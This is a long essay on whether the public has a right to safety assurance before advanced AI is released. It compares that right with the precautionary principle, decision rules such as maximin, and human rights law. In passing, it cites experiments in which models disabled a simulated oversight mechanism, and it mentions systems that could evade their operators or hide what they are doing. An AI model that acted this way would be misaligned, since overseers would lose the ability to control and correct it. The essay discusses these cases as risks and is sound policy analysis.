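Even a perfect poll could not show that the public has a moral right to safety assurance. A dangerous launch might wrong the people who object to it even if they are only 5% of the public, while disliking a harmless launch would not give people a moral claim against it, even if 95% felt that way. A poll is also not a form of consent, because the 16% who favour going ahead cannot agree on behalf of the 64% who do not.

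Polls are better at refuting claims of consent than at proving them. A company that says people would accept the risk if they understood the benefits has to explain why so many refuse after reading about both. Polls also matter to anyone who thinks the public has the authority to set the rules. But a legislature has to exercise that authority, and it can get only loose guidance from opinions that move from 82% to 21% depending on the alternatives offered. No evidence of safety would satisfy the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI, so the right to safety assurance would not give them what they want.

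## How does the claim differ from the precautionary principle?

The voters who told pollsters that companies should hold off on powerful AI until they can show they control it were endorsing the precautionary principle, which shaped German environmental policy in the 1970s and has since spread around the world. Under this principle, people who are unsure whether an activity will do serious damage should take precautions now, without waiting for proof. Governments disregarded the danger of asbestos, for example, when there was no proof that its fibres caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many of the people who had breathed them in.

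The precautionary principle guides governments, whereas a right to safety assurance belongs to individuals. The two often lead to the same demand, so the right may look like the principle restated in the language of rights, but each has problems that the other does not.

### Three strengths of precaution

Writers have proposed many precautionary principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most call for a particular response when there is a threat of a particular kind of damage and the evidence for that threat reaches a particular level.

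Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a mild version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government that extended this rule to AI could not cite scientists' disagreement about extinction as a reason not to regulate. But the rule would not require the government to act, and the government could still refuse because regulation would cost too much or wouldn't work.

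In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on a stronger version at a meeting in Wisconsin convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Under their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. A government that followed this version would have to do something about AI, though it might only require a warning label. The developer would not have to prove safety beyond all doubt, because a burden of proof can come with any standard.

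The strongest and oldest of the three is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). It requires people who propose an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to first examine it exhaustively and demonstrate that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. It then adds a stricter condition, that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

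If we replace "nature" with "humanity", this rule is close to a right to safety assurance. The examination comes first, the developer has to make the case, and nobody may go ahead without understanding the risk. But the developer has to show only that the benefits outweigh the danger, not that the system is safe. The operation on Nick Bostrom's patient might pass that test even with a one-in-five chance of death, as long as the surgeon fully understood the risk.

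### Forbidding everything at once

The best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he does not object to mild versions like Rio's, which he calls truisms. He objects to a version that requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His main complaint is that this version gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

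His examples come from ordinary regulation. Requiring long trials for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water might make people drink more arsenic, because the cost could lead some of them to dig private wells with worse contamination.

The same thing happens with AI. A regulator forbidden to allow any possible threat to life cannot permit an early launch, because it might kill Ann, and cannot prevent one either, because Bernard might die waiting for the AI.

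Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. Rogue computers come to mind easily because films have shown so many of them. People don't readily see a man who dies of heart disease because nobody has yet invented his medicine as a victim of regulation. These biases explain why someone might fear AI too much, but they aren't evidence that the fear is mistaken, since a danger that comes easily to mind can still be real.

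Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, answers that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that often no government had regulated at all. When a government had, the measure was usually minor and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

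This record suggests that governments generally take too little precaution, because a company that can make money now has more influence than the people it might harm later. The record is less helpful for AI, because the public lost very little from a warning label on saccharin but could lose much more from a long delay to a superintelligence that might cure ageing.

Steel also denies that the mild versions are truisms. In a 1998 poll that Sunstein himself cites, nearly one in five Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, also cannot handle a danger with no known probability. An official who left extinction out of the calculation because its probability was unknown would be treating uncertainty as a reason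 for inaction, which even the Rio rule forbids.

### The least bad worst case

Without probabilities, a regulator could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. This rule is far too cautious for general use. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. A regulator following maximin would choose the first, even if the second had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

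In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for a narrower range of cases. Drawing on John Rawls, he set four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

1. Nobody can say reliably how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could turn out unacceptably badly.
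4. The outcomes are realistic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are guesses. In effect, they have argued that AI meets the first condition. They meant this as a reason against restrictions, but it is also a reason to use a rule that doesn't depend on probabilities.

Extinction obviously meets the third condition. The fourth excludes fantasies because, as the University of Twente philosopher Hopster points out, we should not take precautions against every catastrophe that somebody can imagine. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this restriction an "anti-paranoia requirement". The experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism are some evidence that loss of control meets the fourth condition.

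The case for AI is weakest on the second condition. Waiting gives Ann an ordinary life, which she may find good enough, but it gives Bernard only a few months. Most Americans in one of the polls thought an end to disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, so they evidently care about gains above the minimum. Jonathan Aldred, another writer on precaution, interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Extinction may well be one, but Bostrom would deny it, and decision theory can't settle that disagreement.

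An example shows when maximin gives an answer. Suppose a regulator can let a company release a powerful AI system now or make the company wait until the system is shown to be safe. If the system is dangerous, releasing it now would kill everybody, while testing would reveal the danger in time. If it is safe, a pandemic may be coming that only this system could prevent.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe and a pandemic is coming |
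|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 billion deaths | No deaths |
| Wait for assurance | No deaths | 800 million deaths |

The worst result of releasing the system is 8 billion deaths and the worst result of waiting is 800 million, so under maximin the regulator should wait. The same is true for any pandemic that would leave survivors. If the pandemic would also kill everyone, the two worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice.

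Now suppose the regulator learns that the system has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and the pandemic has a 50% chance of occurring. Releasing the system now would lead to 8,000 expected deaths, while waiting would lead to 400 million. Under maximin, the regulator should still wait, which is absurd. Gardiner's first condition prevents this by limiting the rule to cases where the regulator has no such probabilities.

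The table also holds only if testing finds every dangerous system. If some dangers would escape any test, 8 billion people may still die after a regulator waits and then approves the system, so the worst cases are again equal. A related rule, minimax regret, still favors waiting. It compares each choice with the best the regulator could have done in the same circumstances, and picks the one whose greatest possible shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Where everyone would die either way, there is no regret. The greatest possible regret is therefore 8 billion deaths for releasing now and 800 million for waiting.

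These two rules can also conflict, so people who agree to be cautious may still disagree about what to do. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink there. Experts disagree about whether the lake needs the iron, will recover without it, or will die regardless. If losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5, the worst result of adding iron is −17, when the lake dies anyway, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Doing nothing is therefore the maximin choice. But the largest possible regret from adding iron is 5, when it makes no difference to the lake, while the largest from doing nothing is 7, when iron would have saved the lake. Adding iron is therefore the minimax regret choice. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax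 regret because it also counts missed benefits.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions even in the standard environmental cases. It argues that a few practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that ranking precautions by strength makes little sense. The comparison has some appeal, since a captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, whereas following maximin might well have kept the ship in harbour.

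### Matching the precaution to the threat

Sunstein has proposed replacements for the principle he attacked. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he combined a rule for catastrophes with rules for irreversible harms and for margins of safety against lesser risks. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three reasons why it makes sense to guard against the worst case when it is a catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Finally, a danger with known odds differs from one without.

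In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, an ordinary expected-value calculation already favours precaution, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny probability matters. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, for example, amounts to one expected death. In the third, nobody can assign probabilities. In the fourth, the very worst outcomes are more likely than the merely bad ones. This might be true of AI if a system able to evade its operators at all would be hard to stop before it caused the worst outcomes.

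The precautionary principle also does not always require a ban. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes versions that merely permit regulation, versions that require a margin of safety or the best available technology, and versions that ban an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a version that requires people who impose a possible risk to disclose what they know about it. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. A right to safety assurance is closest to the ban Stewart describes and demands more than disclosure, which would inform the public about the danger without letting them stop it.

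Steel turned this idea of matching into a test of whether a precautionary principle is proportional. The principle must not recommend against its own precautions, and it must choose the least costly of the precautions that meet this condition. To apply the test, a regulator sets a safety target, then looks for the lowest level of evidence that triggers a response without making the principle contradict itself.

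Suppose a regulator must avoid any option that could lead to a catastrophe nobody can rule out. The regulator then can't release the AI system, because people might lose control of it, and can't wait, because a pandemic might arrive that only the system could stop. The rule therefore needs to require more evidence. Suppose it applies only when somebody has described how the catastrophe would happen and some experimental evidence supports that description. Loss of control arguably meets this standard. Pandemics do happen, but there is much less evidence that one would arrive during the wait and that only this system could stop it, so under the revised rule the regulator should wait.

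The answer could change if a lethal virus were already spreading and the system had designed a vaccine that worked in animals, because both threats would then qualify. The regulator would have to look for a narrower precaution, such as letting a few scientists use the system on isolated computers until they had the vaccine. If that kept the public as safe as a complete halt would, Steel's second requirement would rule out the halt.

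Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to extinction by AI and conclude that international law obliges states to reduce the risk. They observe that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but that people generally accept that the chance is above zero. By Steel's test, a chance above zero is not enough to justify precaution, because there is also some chance that a delay would lead to catastrophe. The argument also needs evidence of a credible mechanism by which AI could cause extinction, and such evidence exists.

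### What a right adds

Suppose a regulator ignores the precautionary principle and lets a company release an untested AI system. By that principle, the regulator has made a bad decision, much as if it had wasted public money. Citizens may protest, but the decision does not wrong any of them in particular. But if the public has a right to safety assurance, the company has wronged everyone it put in danger, and each of them has standing to complain.

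The UN's Rio Declaration covers precaution and individual entitlements in separate principles. Under Principle 15, states should take a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Under Principle 10, individuals should have access to information about hazardous activities in their communities, a chance to take part in decisions, and effective access to courts or agencies that can provide a remedy. The General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature offered people redress only once their environment had suffered damage. Neither document gives anyone a personal claim that an activity be shown to be safe before it starts.

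Small gains to many people also do not easily outweigh a right. Suppose a factory would make paint a dollar cheaper for 300 million customers but expose forty nearby households to untested fumes. A regulator that takes precautions in proportion to their cost might accept some uncertainty to save customers $300 million. But if each household has a right, we should compare its complaint with that of a single customer, who would lose a dollar, so the factory would have to wait for the tests.

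The paint factory is easier to judge than AI because a customer stands to lose only a dollar, while Bernard stands to lose his life. Even if many small gains can't add up to outweigh a right, that doesn't defeat his complaint, because his loss is large.

Someone can accept the precautionary principle without accepting that the public has a right to require proof of safety. Suppose a mining company wants to dredge the seabed around an uninhabited island, and biologists don't yet understand the reef there. A utilitarian who thinks all talk of moral rights is confused could still want the company to wait. She could support strict AI testing for the same reason, as a sensible policy that a government may drop when circumstances change.

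One can also accept the right without accepting the precautionary principle. A tenant on the twelfth floor takes the lift every day. Engineers understand lifts thoroughly and accidents are rare, so there is no scientific uncertainty for the principle to address. She may still insist that her landlord have this lift inspected and show her the certificate. Someone could agree that the landlord owes her this while sharing Sunstein's doubts about precaution and wanting governments to use cost-benefit analysis wherever they can.

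The precautionary principle also covers harms that are hard to describe as violations of rights. A reef has no rights on most views, and a person born in 2230 who owes her existence to a reckless launch can't easily claim that it wronged her. A regulator guided by precaution can act on the damage alone, without finding a victim who has a valid complaint. Unlike a bare right to evidence, the principle also offers some guidance on how to act without probabilities.

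Unlike the mild version of the principle, the right requires that someone other than the developer see the evidence. A company that took every sensible precaution in private might satisfy the mild version, but nobody outside the company would have any assurance that its AI was safe. Wingspread comes closer to this requirement. Its participants wanted the process of applying the principle to be "open, informed and democratic" and to include people who might be affected, as SEHN records.

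The political philosopher Simon Caney combined rights with precaution in an argument about climate change, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that if one course of action might plausibly violate people's rights and another would not, we must take the second, however unlikely the violation. Caney's rule favours waiting for assurance that AI is safe if nobody has a right to the cures that waiting might delay.

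But Caney relied on two facts about the climate that may not hold for AI. Rich countries could cut their emissions without anyone losing a human right, and most of the benefits of continuing to emit would go to the people creating the risk. Delaying AI could lead to deaths among the sick and the poor. Caney's rule also ignores probability, so it depends heavily on how "plausibly" is defined. Without a demanding test of plausibility, it would forbid everyday activities such as cooking.

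Druzin and colleagues try to combine the precautionary principle with the right to life in a similar way in law. They use the principle to explain why states must act before the science is settled, and the right to explain why states owe this to people. Even if courts accepted that argument, the duty would fall on governments, and a developer would owe the public only what governments chose to require.

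### Freedom to build

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle suggests the opposite default to precaution, which is that people may build what they like and anyone who wants to stop them has to show the harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended that default for new technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He holds that governments should let inventors experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that the result will do serious harm, and should deal with most problems as they arise.

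There are good arguments against the precautionary principle. In 1903 the Wright brothers could not have shown that air travel was safe, however long they studied it on the ground. Engineers learned to build safer aircraft by flying them and finding out why some crashed. Inventions such as vaccines have also protected people from older dangers, so a society that blocks risky inventions may end up less safe. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames them for the victims of a product they approved but seldom notices the victims of a delay. Businesses can also use precaution to hinder competitors. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops. A large AI company might similarly welcome safety tests that its smaller rivals could not afford.

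The Wright brothers' method of trial and error works only if somebody survives the mistakes, so Thierer's default of permitting innovation is a poor fit for a system that might kill everyone.

Even someone who isn't especially afraid of risk has a reason to wait when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming. Economists call this option value. For example, there is value in waiting a year to decide whether to log a rainforest, because logging it would destroy it for good. Sunstein (2006) accepts this reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

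Suppose, for illustration, that a successful AI launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous. Launching now is worth 95 − 50, or 45 on average. Now suppose the company can wait a year for a test that shows whether the system is dangerous, and that people lose 10 from the delay. If the company then launches only a safe system, the average result is 95 − 10, or 85. If the company learns nothing during the year and launches anyway, the average result is 35. A test that never fails a safe system is worth waiting for if it catches more than one in five dangerous systems.

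Waiting also does irreversible harm, because patients die during that year. The 10 has to include those deaths, and Bernard would put it much higher. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban, as Bostrom fears. Unlike extinction, though, a ban can be reversed, because a legislature can repeal it.

Mill's harm principle may be more open to precaution than Thierer's supporters suppose. The police may stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone, and the more severe a harm is, the less likely it has to be before a government may prevent it. Some philosophers therefore treat precaution as an extension of the harm principle to cases in which nobody can state a probability. They add that probability hardly matters for the gravest harms, as long as the threat is scientifically plausible. That goes too far if it means that a plausible one-in-a-billion danger justifies a ban, but Mill's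 principle leaves room for restricting an activity that might plausibly kill everyone.

The default also affects what people learn about a system's dangers. A company that must demonstrate safety before release has a reason to investigate, whereas one that may release its system until somebody else proves harm has a reason not to look, and critics who cannot examine the system have little chance of finding any danger themselves. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes that the two sides share the burden. Those who want regulation must give some evidence that the activity could do serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to go ahead must supply information about it. Under this proposal, the makers of a spam filter could release it right away, because nobody has a credible account of how it could cause such harm. The developer of a system that can plan for months, write its own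 successors and hide what it is doing would have to open its records first.

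## Does human rights law already contain such a right?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges every state to act against the danger of extinction by AI. They claim that precaution is a general principle of international law, so states may not wait for scientific proof before acting. They add that the human right to life gives each state a duty to protect people (a "positive obligation") as well as a duty not to kill them. They conclude that these two rules together require states to regulate AI even while scientists disagree about the danger.

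If this is correct, people already have something like a right to safety assurance, but the duty falls on their governments, not on developers.

### Is precaution a rule of international law?

The evidence that international law requires precaution is strongest for the environment. States have written precaution into treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity and the sea. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 2024 the full tribunal advised that states must take a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea.

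However, a trend towards accepting the precautionary principle as customary law does not yet make it so. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, ruling in 2006 on genetically modified crops, knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as general or customary law. The WTO's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

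Extinction by AI is not an environmental problem in the usual sense, so the argument depends on extending the precautionary principle beyond environmental law. Druzin and colleagues point out that states already apply precaution to food, chemicals and biotechnology, and that a European Union court has applied it to health and consumer safety in general. They also observe that environmental law was always partly about protecting people. This second point is weaker, because states often make rules for similar purposes without agreeing that a rule for one subject governs the others.

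Even where precaution applies, it may only permit a state to act. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country could therefore probably defend a rule requiring proof of safety before a powerful AI model is sold there against a trade complaint, even if most scientists thought extinction unlikely. The ruling does not help citizens whose government does not want to regulate AI.

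### The duty to protect life

The right to life gives citizens a stronger basis for demanding safety assurance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, protects this right. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private parties. It adds that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The duty resembles the right to safety assurance in this respect, since a county that never inspects its bridge wrongs even the people who cross it safely.

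The European Court of Human Rights set a stricter test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and shot his father dead. The Court held that the police would have breached the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life" of a particular person, and it found no breach of that right. The test makes sense for police officers, who cannot guard everyone against every possible attacker. But a claim about AI would almost certainly fail it, because nobody can say whom the system would kill or when.

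The European Court of Human Rights expects more of a state when the danger comes from a hazardous activity or a foreseeable disaster. In 1993 methane exploded in a rubbish tip on the edge of Istanbul, and the landslide buried the slum below, killing 39 people. In 2000 mudslides killed people in a Russian town whose authorities had neglected its defences. The families won both cases, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* and *Budayeva v. Russia*. According to the guide by the Court's registry (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private. They must also make operators take practical steps to protect people, and give the public the information it needs to assess the risk.

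Someone drafting a law on powerful AI could start from that list. But the Court requires a "real" risk, which it defines as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and the threat must be close in place and time. Governments also have a wide choice of measures, known as their margin of appreciation, and the Court won't impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. It can require a government to have a licensing system without requiring applicants to prove that their activity is safe.

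A claimant need not always prove exactly how a danger would harm her. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), people had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste across part of Campania for years. The Court found it enough that the authorities knew about the pollution and that the residents had lived for a long time in the places the authorities had identified. Residents did not have to link a particular pollutant to a particular illness. A claimant could similarly argue that she need not describe exactly how an AI would kill her. But the waste in Campania was already there, whereas people still dispute whether any developer will build an AI that could escape control.

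### The gold mine and the islands

The judgment that comes closest to recognising a right to safety assurance is *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). In January 2000 a dam broke at a gold-processing site in Baia Mare and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water contaminated with cyanide. According to the Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, a local man, Vasile Tătar, believed that the pollution had given his son asthma, but the authorities dismissed his complaints. He and his son relied on the right to life, but the Strasbourg court decided the case under the right to respect for private and family life, as it often does with pollution.

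The Court ruled against Romania even though it did not accept that the applicants had proved that the cyanide made the asthma worse. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, records that the state had a duty to assess the risks both when it granted the operating permit and afterwards. ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009) adds that Romania had not let the public see the scientific studies, and that the Court twice referred to the precautionary principle.

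The Tătars won without proving that the cyanide had injured anyone in the family, because Romania had a duty to assess the risk and give them access to the evidence. However, the Court did not hold that the mine should have stayed shut until its owner proved it safe. The parties also agreed that cyanide is poisonous, whereas a claim about AI would ask judges to apply the same duty to a hazard whose existence is in question.

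Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat to life need not be imminent. A group of Torres Strait Islanders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Australia had done too little about climate change, and that the rising sea could make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee was willing to consider a danger that far away, but it found no breach of the right to life because it thought Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to their homes and to their culture.

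A government could give the same answer about a superintelligence it expects in the 2040s, but the answer would be weaker if officials took seriously Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade.

### From polluted water to AI

Druzin and colleagues connect precaution to the right to life through the idea that a right must work in practice. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, argued that states have to deal with the causes of a threat because they cannot step in at the very last minute. This is especially true of extinction. Druzin and colleagues therefore conclude that the duty to protect life must include precaution against any grave, large-scale threat, even an uncertain one. States would have to assess the risks of AI, license and supervise its development, and prosecute people responsible for AI systems that kill.

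The analogy with pollution is reasonable, since a person loses the same right whether a chemical or a computer kills her. But the UN Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development, and a government could reply that it never agreed to extend that approach to software.

Druzin and colleagues' second argument is that no benefit of AI could be proportionate to the extinction of humanity. That is surely true of extinction itself, but a court would have to rule beforehand, when there is only a chance of it, and the argument does not establish how large a chance is disproportionate.

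General Comment 36 contains a passage that fits AI better. In it, the Committee says that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless someone has established that their use complies with the right to life. This is a demand for assurance before a kind of AI is deployed. But it covers only weapons, and the Committee's comments are guidance that states can ignore. In an earlier comment, printed in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comments and Recommendations*, the Committee counted the design, testing and deployment of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life, but the states that had such weapons kept them.

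### Who would have to prove it?

The most famous argument for requiring whoever creates a risk to prove safety comes from a dissenting judge at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. New Zealand had sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 1974 the Court ended the case because France had promised to stop those tests, but it allowed New Zealand to return if the basis of the judgment changed. When France resumed testing in 1995, now underground, New Zealand asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful, or at least unlawful until France had assessed their environmental effects to international standards.

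The International Court of Justice dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3. It held that the 1974 judgment had been about tests in the atmosphere, and did not decide whether the disputed tests were safe. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented (International Court of Justice, 1995). He thought it unfair to expect New Zealand to prove a danger when France held the information. France's lawyers dismissed New Zealand's fears as "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions", although France had allowed only three limited outside investigations at one of its test sites, Mururoa atoll, and none at the other, where the larger explosions took place.

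In his dissent, Weeramantry described a principle of environmental law that whoever threatens damage must prove it will not happen. He considered this principle well enough established for the Court to use. But he did not need it, because he thought New Zealand had produced enough evidence under the ordinary burden of proof, including signs that earlier explosions had cracked the atoll and made part of it sink.

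Fifteen years later, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had to prove that a mill on their shared river was harmless. Uruguay objected that their treaty did not require this, and the Court agreed. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. The *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* complained that the other judges had declined to discuss the precautionary principle "for reasons which escape my comprehension".

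*Pulp Mills* gave later claimants part of what New Zealand had wanted. The Court held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that might seriously harm a neighbouring state. But the state carrying out the assessment decides what it covers, and the assessment does not have to convince the neighbour.

Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, sees a shift in who must prove that an activity is harmless. States have agreed to such a shift for some activities. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, France and Britain could keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea only if they reported studies showing that it would do no harm. Druzin and colleagues concede that a general reversal of the burden of proof still lacks enough international support, but argue that it would be logical for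 AI because developers are best placed to investigate their own products. They would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude every large model on sale today, because nobody fully understands how any of them works.

### What the climate cases changed

Judges have recently extended human rights law furthest in cases about climate change. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland's inadequate climate policy breached the right to private and family life. The case concerned a danger that threatens everybody, comes largely from private businesses, and has yet to do much of its harm.

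The four women who also applied as individuals failed. The Court requires individuals to show that climate change exposes them to unusually intense harm, because otherwise anyone could sue. Oddly, this rule would prevent any individual from suing over extinction by AI, the worst possible threat to life, because everyone faces the same danger. An association might still be able to sue, though the Court designed its rule on associations for climate cases.

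The Court also relied on strong scientific evidence. It took as fact that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" that climate change exists and threatens human rights. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it records that some experts find loss of control implausible. Judges might more readily accept the danger that people will misuse AI to make weapons, because that danger is easier to test.

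On the same day, the Court rejected a claim by six young people living in Portugal against 32 other countries. It agreed, according to its guide, that climate change is a truly existential problem for humanity, but held that the applicants could sue only the country they lived in. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view of whom a state must protect, including people abroad if the state's activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018).

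In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reports that both treaties and customary law require states to act with due diligence and do their utmost to limit climate change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. In principle, then, Bangladesh could complain about another country's emissions without first proving that they had flooded Bangladesh. The Earth.Org article *ICJ Advisory Opinion* notes that the Court treated precaution as a guiding principle within the law. That supports the first step of the argument about AI, although a guiding principle is weaker than a rule.

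Earlier that month the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had published its own opinion, recognising a human right to a healthy climate and calling for a heightened standard of diligence. Neither opinion is about AI, and no court appears to have applied any of these duties to the danger of advanced AI. The nearest official text, a 2024 Council of Europe treaty, requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but leaves the decision to governments.

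### Companies and the United States

Human rights treaties bind states, so a developer that deploys an untested model breaks none of them, although its government might by allowing it. In 2011 the United Nations adopted guiding principles under which businesses should respect human rights, but these are not legally binding. National courts can sometimes draw on human rights to impose duties on companies. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court held on that basis that Shell owes people a duty of care over its emissions, though it refused to order a specific cut. A judge might reason the same way about an AI company and be equally reluctant to say exactly what the company must do.

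The larger gap is the United States, home to many of the leading developers. It joined the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply the treaty directly, and it does not let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. It has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. China, the other leading AI power, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state, but a claimant would still need to find a court willing to hear the case.

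American constitutional law offers even less support for such a right. In the early 1980s, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had good reason to suspect that a man was beating his son, Joshua DeShaney. They took notes but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the county had not violated the Constitution, which limits what the government may do to people but does not generally require it to protect them from each other.

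The main exception is for people in government custody. Some lower courts also hold officials responsible for dangers they created themselves, and a claimant might argue that an agency created such a danger by paying for a dangerous model. But the Constitution did not require a county to protect a boy it knew to be in danger, so judges are unlikely to find in it a duty to protect the whole country from a danger that scientists dispute.

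### A right to the cure

Bernard, who may die waiting for an AI to cure him, can appeal to human rights too. A second 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The right to life also partly supports him. The UN Human Rights Committee lists deadly diseases among the threats that states should address. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has urged governments to use AI to protect life and health.

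The committee that monitors the second Covenant discussed this conflict in a 2020 comment. It said that precaution should not obstruct beneficial science, but that states should act when science might do unacceptable harm, including threats to life and serious, irreversible damage. Bernard could cite this comment against a ban on all medical AI, but he would have more trouble using it to demand the release of a system that might kill everyone.

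He would also have to distinguish *Hristozov v. Bulgaria* (2012). Cancer patients who had run out of conventional treatments wanted an experimental drug that no country had licensed. A company was willing to supply it free, but the Bulgarian authorities refused permission. The Strasbourg court found no breach of the patients' rights, though the judges split four to three on the right to private life. If a state may withhold an unproven drug from dying patients who accept the risk to themselves, it may surely withhold an unproven AI system that also endangers people who have not accepted the risk.

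The right to science is therefore a better argument against careless regulation than against regulation in general. A government that kept a safe and useful diagnostic program off the market for years without evidence of danger would be open to criticism under that right.

### What a person could claim today

A farmer in Bangladesh has no international court where she can sue the United States over an American AI model. Her government could bring a case in the International Court of Justice only if the United States consented, and it withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. An American can vote, rely on any statutes that apply, or sue a developer in civil court, as a coalition of advocacy organisations has done. The Constitution is unlikely to help.

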